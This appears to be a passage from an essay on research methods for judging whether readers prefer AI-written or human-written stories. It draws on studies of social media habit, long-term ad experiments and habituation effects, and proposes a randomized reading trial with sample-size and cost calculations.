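Researchers who aggregate choices hope that individual mistakes cancel out. If some judges tend to pick whichever story comes first, showing the stories in random order keeps that habit from biasing the average. But if judges favour longer stories regardless of merit, and the AI stories are always longer, collecting more votes makes the estimate more precise without removing its bias towards the AI stories. Beshears and colleagues give employees' holdings of company stock as a likely example of an error that many people share. An average also hides differences in taste, so a library whose readers split 54 to 46 between two kinds of book should stock both.

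Reported preferences can reveal problems that don't show up in purchases. Beshears and colleagues cite figures from about 2000, when 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year but then started again. Cigarette sales alone would have suggested that they were happy to smoke. Researchers can also ask people how confident they are in a choice. Investors who picked cheap index funds were more confident than those who picked expensive ones, so a study of AI stories might give less weight to picks that readers were unsure about.

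Embarrassment can distort these reports. In *Demand for Conversational AI* (2026), Ash, Capozza and Galletta asked 1,989 Americans about using AI for purposes ranging from paperwork to romance. Respondents said they were less interested than they thought other people were, especially in less popular uses such as romance. Ash, Capozza and Galletta interpret this as stigma making people understate their interest, but respondents may just overestimate other people's interest.

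Informed preferences are the choices of people who know the subject well and have no conflict of interest. The MFA-trained readers in the imitation study had the knowledge, but they were also writers who may have to compete with AI for work. Editors or librarians might be better judges, though they too may value things in a story that most readers don't.

The alternative is to inform ordinary readers, but a little information often changes nothing. Beshears and colleagues describe a two-page survey that taught employees about their employer's matching contributions to their savings but didn't lead those who were missing out to enrol. Similarly, telling readers that a model often writes about lighthouses probably has less effect than having them read ten of its stories.

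### Paying people to use less

Structural estimation starts with a mathematical model of how people behave, including their mistakes. Researchers fit the model to data, then decide which parts represent what people want.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, did this for social media. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. A random group earned $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use of social media, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. The rest served as a comparison:

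| Period | Reduction in daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with payment | 56 minutes (39%) |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes |

People had no financial reason to use the apps less after the payments ended, so the later reductions are evidence of habit. The researchers also let a random group set daily time limits for their own apps. Without being paid to cut back, this group used the apps 22 minutes less per day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits. People who would pay to limit their own future use evidently expect to use the apps more than they want to.

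From these results, the model estimates that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because today's use strengthens tomorrow's habit. The estimate depends on technical assumptions, such as how quickly habits decay, and on the normative assumption that people's advance plans are what they really want. If the reader who planned a book on Sunday didn't realise how tired they would be on Thursday, the model would wrongly count opening the feed as a failure of self-control. Researchers could run the same experiment on an app for AI stories, but it would have the same problem.

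Payments also let researchers test whether using less makes people better off. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary, reports that overall wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the group that earned the bonus. Most of this gain came from better concentration, and neither happiness nor life satisfaction changed significantly.

Effects in other experiments have also been small. Allcott and colleagues (2025) compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for one week. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, though the Instagram result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (Reason, 2025).

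Going without a product can also change how much people value it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), people deactivated Facebook for four weeks. They learned less about the news during the break, but afterwards they used Facebook less and valued it less. Existing estimates of AI's value come from people who haven't tried going without it. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a 2026 working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, surveyed Americans on how much they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, while the median rose from $3.40 to $11.40. A minority of people value chatbots very highly, but half would give them up for $11.40 or less. Nobody knows whether these figures would be lower after a month without chatbots, and they cover all uses, not just reading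 what AI writes.

### How Google measures what users learn

If a search engine shows more adverts, people click on more of them at first, but may learn to ignore them over several months. A long A/B test mixes these two effects. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways Google separates them.

One method is to run the test, typically for about three months, and then give both groups the same version. Since both groups now see the same thing, any difference in how often they click must come from what they saw before. The drawback is that the results arrive only at the end.

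To follow the learning as it happens, Google also picks new users at random each day, shows them the changed version for that day only, and compares them with people who have had it all along. Both groups see the same page, and only their past experience differs. Across ten changes, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level and then flattened out. Based on short tests, it might have seemed better to show more adverts. Because of these long-run effects, Google instead cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

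A music service could use the same method by giving a random group of listeners more AI tracks for three months, then giving everyone the same playlists. If that group then skipped more songs than other listeners, they may have learned to expect less from unfamiliar music. Platforms can also study many changes at once. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook keeps a "holdout" group of users who see none of the changes it is testing. A platform adding AI content could keep a similar group who see none of that content.

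These methods are good at showing that behaviour has changed, but not at showing whether people welcome the change. Someone who skips fewer songs may like the music more or may have stopped paying attention.

### Separating the first reaction from habituation

A recent paper on medical software gives names to the effects that a long trial should separate. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, are mainly interested in doctors who use an algorithm's advice repeatedly, but their definitions also work for readers. Suppose that four random groups rate a story in week 6 of a trial, on a seven-point scale. The ratings are invented:

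| Weeks 1–5 | Week 6 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human stories | Human story | 5.0 |
| Human stories | AI story | 5.3 |
| AI stories | AI story | 4.9 |
| AI stories | Human story | 5.0 |

The immediate effect is how a first AI story compares with another human one, 5.3 − 5.0 = +0.3. The habituation effect compares people who have had AI stories all along with people reading their first, 4.9 − 5.3 = −0.4. Adding the two gives the global effect of reading AI stories throughout instead of human ones:

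+0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

The last row gives the effect of weeks of AI stories on how much people enjoy human ones, which is zero here. Wang and Baiocchi call this the skilling effect, because for doctors it would show whether relying on the algorithm had made them worse at working without it.

In a simpler trial, researchers would toss a coin before each story to decide whether the reader gets a human or an AI one. But then nobody would read only AI stories. In Wang and Baiocchi's simple models, a long trial like this measures only half of the habituation effect. The result here would be 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1, so the researchers would conclude that people should read AI stories throughout, even though they would enjoy human ones more.

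Wang and Baiocchi instead propose a trial in which some people always get the algorithm's help, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. This design requires more participants. In one set of simulations, it needed about 175 people to become more accurate than randomising each decision when past exposure mattered a lot, and about 3,700 when it mattered little. Only 51 of the 274 earlier trials they reviewed had dealt with people adapting to the algorithm.

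### A trial of human and AI stories

Researchers could combine these methods in a trial that tests whether a quick choice predicts what people want after weeks of reading:

- **Before the trial.** Readers make blind comparisons between human and AI stories, and say which kind they would like to read for the next two months.
- **Weeks 1–8.** Each reader gets three new stories a week from a human library or an AI library, chosen at random. Half of the readers in each group know who wrote the stories. Anyone can stop reading or switch libraries at any time. A smaller group gets human stories for seven weeks and AI stories in week 8.
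- **Weeks 9 and 10.** Everyone gets the same unlabelled mixture of new human and AI stories.
- **At the end.** Researchers tell all readers who wrote what and show them their earlier picks and ratings. Each reader gets $20 and can either keep it or buy three months of one library. Both libraries cost the same, and the price varies at random between readers. Readers choose again after a month without any stories, and a coin toss decides which of the two choices counts.

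The main comparisons would show the following:

| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled AI and human stories in week 1 | The immediate effect of the writing |
| Unlabelled AI stories in week 8, for people who have read AI all along and people new to it | Habituation |
| The same library with and without labels | The label effect, and whether it fades |
| How many people leave each library | Which one people would rather get away from |
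| Ratings in weeks 9 and 10, by original library | Whether past reading changes how people judge the same stories |
| Each reader's first blind picks and final purchase | How well a quick choice predicts an experienced and informed one |
| The final purchase and the one a month later | Whether a break cures boredom |

Researchers should compare readers by the library they started with, even if they later switched. Otherwise the AI library's results would leave out the unhappiest readers, who switched away from it, and the library would look better than it was.

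When readers make the final purchase, they have more experience than when they made their first blind picks, they know who wrote the stories, and they are giving up money. If the purchase and the picks disagree, any of these differences could be the reason. To isolate the effect of disclosure, a random half of the readers who had no labels could make their final purchase before learning who wrote what. Any difference between their purchases and those of the other half would come from the disclosure.

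### How many readers and stories?

Suppose that 54% of people would choose the AI library. To have an 80% chance of telling this apart from an even split, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a study needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.04² = 1,225

independent choices. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the 0.04 is the difference between 54% and 50%. People who keep the cash don't choose either library, so if a third of readers did that, the study would need about 1,840 readers.

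The calculation changes when choices come in clusters, for example if each reader compares several pairs of stories. The number of choices needed is then

1,225 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of choices in each cluster, and ρ is how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If each reader makes ten choices and ρ is 0.1, the study needs about 2,330 choices from 233 readers.

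Choices also cluster by story. In the New York Times quiz, the AI's share of the picks had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between pairs, which gives ρ = 0.08² / 0.25 ≈ 0.026. That figure comes from only five pairs, so the following numbers are rough. They assume that each person judges one pair:

| People judging each pair | Pairs needed | Total choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,225 | 1,225 |
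| 20 | 92 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 44 | 4,400 |
| 86,000 | 32 | About 2.8 million |

The study needs at least 32 pairs, however many people take part. It should also use several AI models and many human authors, or the result might depend on one model's tendencies or one novelist's talent.

A study needs more readers to find out whether the eight weeks of reading changed people's choices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% in one group and 54% in another, it needs about 2,450 readers in each. With 1,000 in each, the difference would have to be 6.3 percentage points for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

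### Cost, dropout and changing models

A trial that ended with 2,000 readers would cost roughly $185,000, not counting staff. Paying $50 each to 2,220 recruits, to allow for one in ten leaving, would cost $111,000. The $20 payments at the end would add $40,000. The AI stories would cost almost nothing, but 100 human stories of 2,000 words would cost about $33,000 at the rate in the imitation study, which paid writers $75 for up to 450 words.

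People should get the $50 for answering surveys, even if they stop reading. Otherwise they might keep reading for the money, and researchers couldn't use the number who stopped as evidence of what people wanted.

Readers who leave the study altogether are a bigger problem than those who stop reading but keep answering surveys, because the second group still provides useful data. Suppose 10% of readers leave and 54% of the rest choose the AI library. The true share who prefer the AI library is 48.6% (0.9 × 54%) if all the missing readers would have chosen human stories, and 58.6% if they would all have chosen AI. So even a fairly low dropout rate could hide which library most people prefer, and adding more readers wouldn't help if the same share left.

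New AI models would probably come out during the trial. Researchers could generate all the stories in advance, which would prevent model changes from affecting the comparison, but the results would describe an older model. Or they could add stories from new models as they appear and have readers start in different months. On any given date, some readers would be in their first week and others in their eighth, so researchers could separate the effect of a better model from the effect of longer exposure.

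A fixed library also leaves out stories that an AI writes at a reader's request, and these may be a large part of the AI's appeal. Wang and Baiocchi limit their method to algorithms that stay the same, and note that language models can adapt to their users. Researchers could add a group of readers who request their own stories, but if those readers were happier, it might be because they chose the subject. A fair comparison would also need human authors who take requests, and hiring them would cost far more than the rest of the trial.
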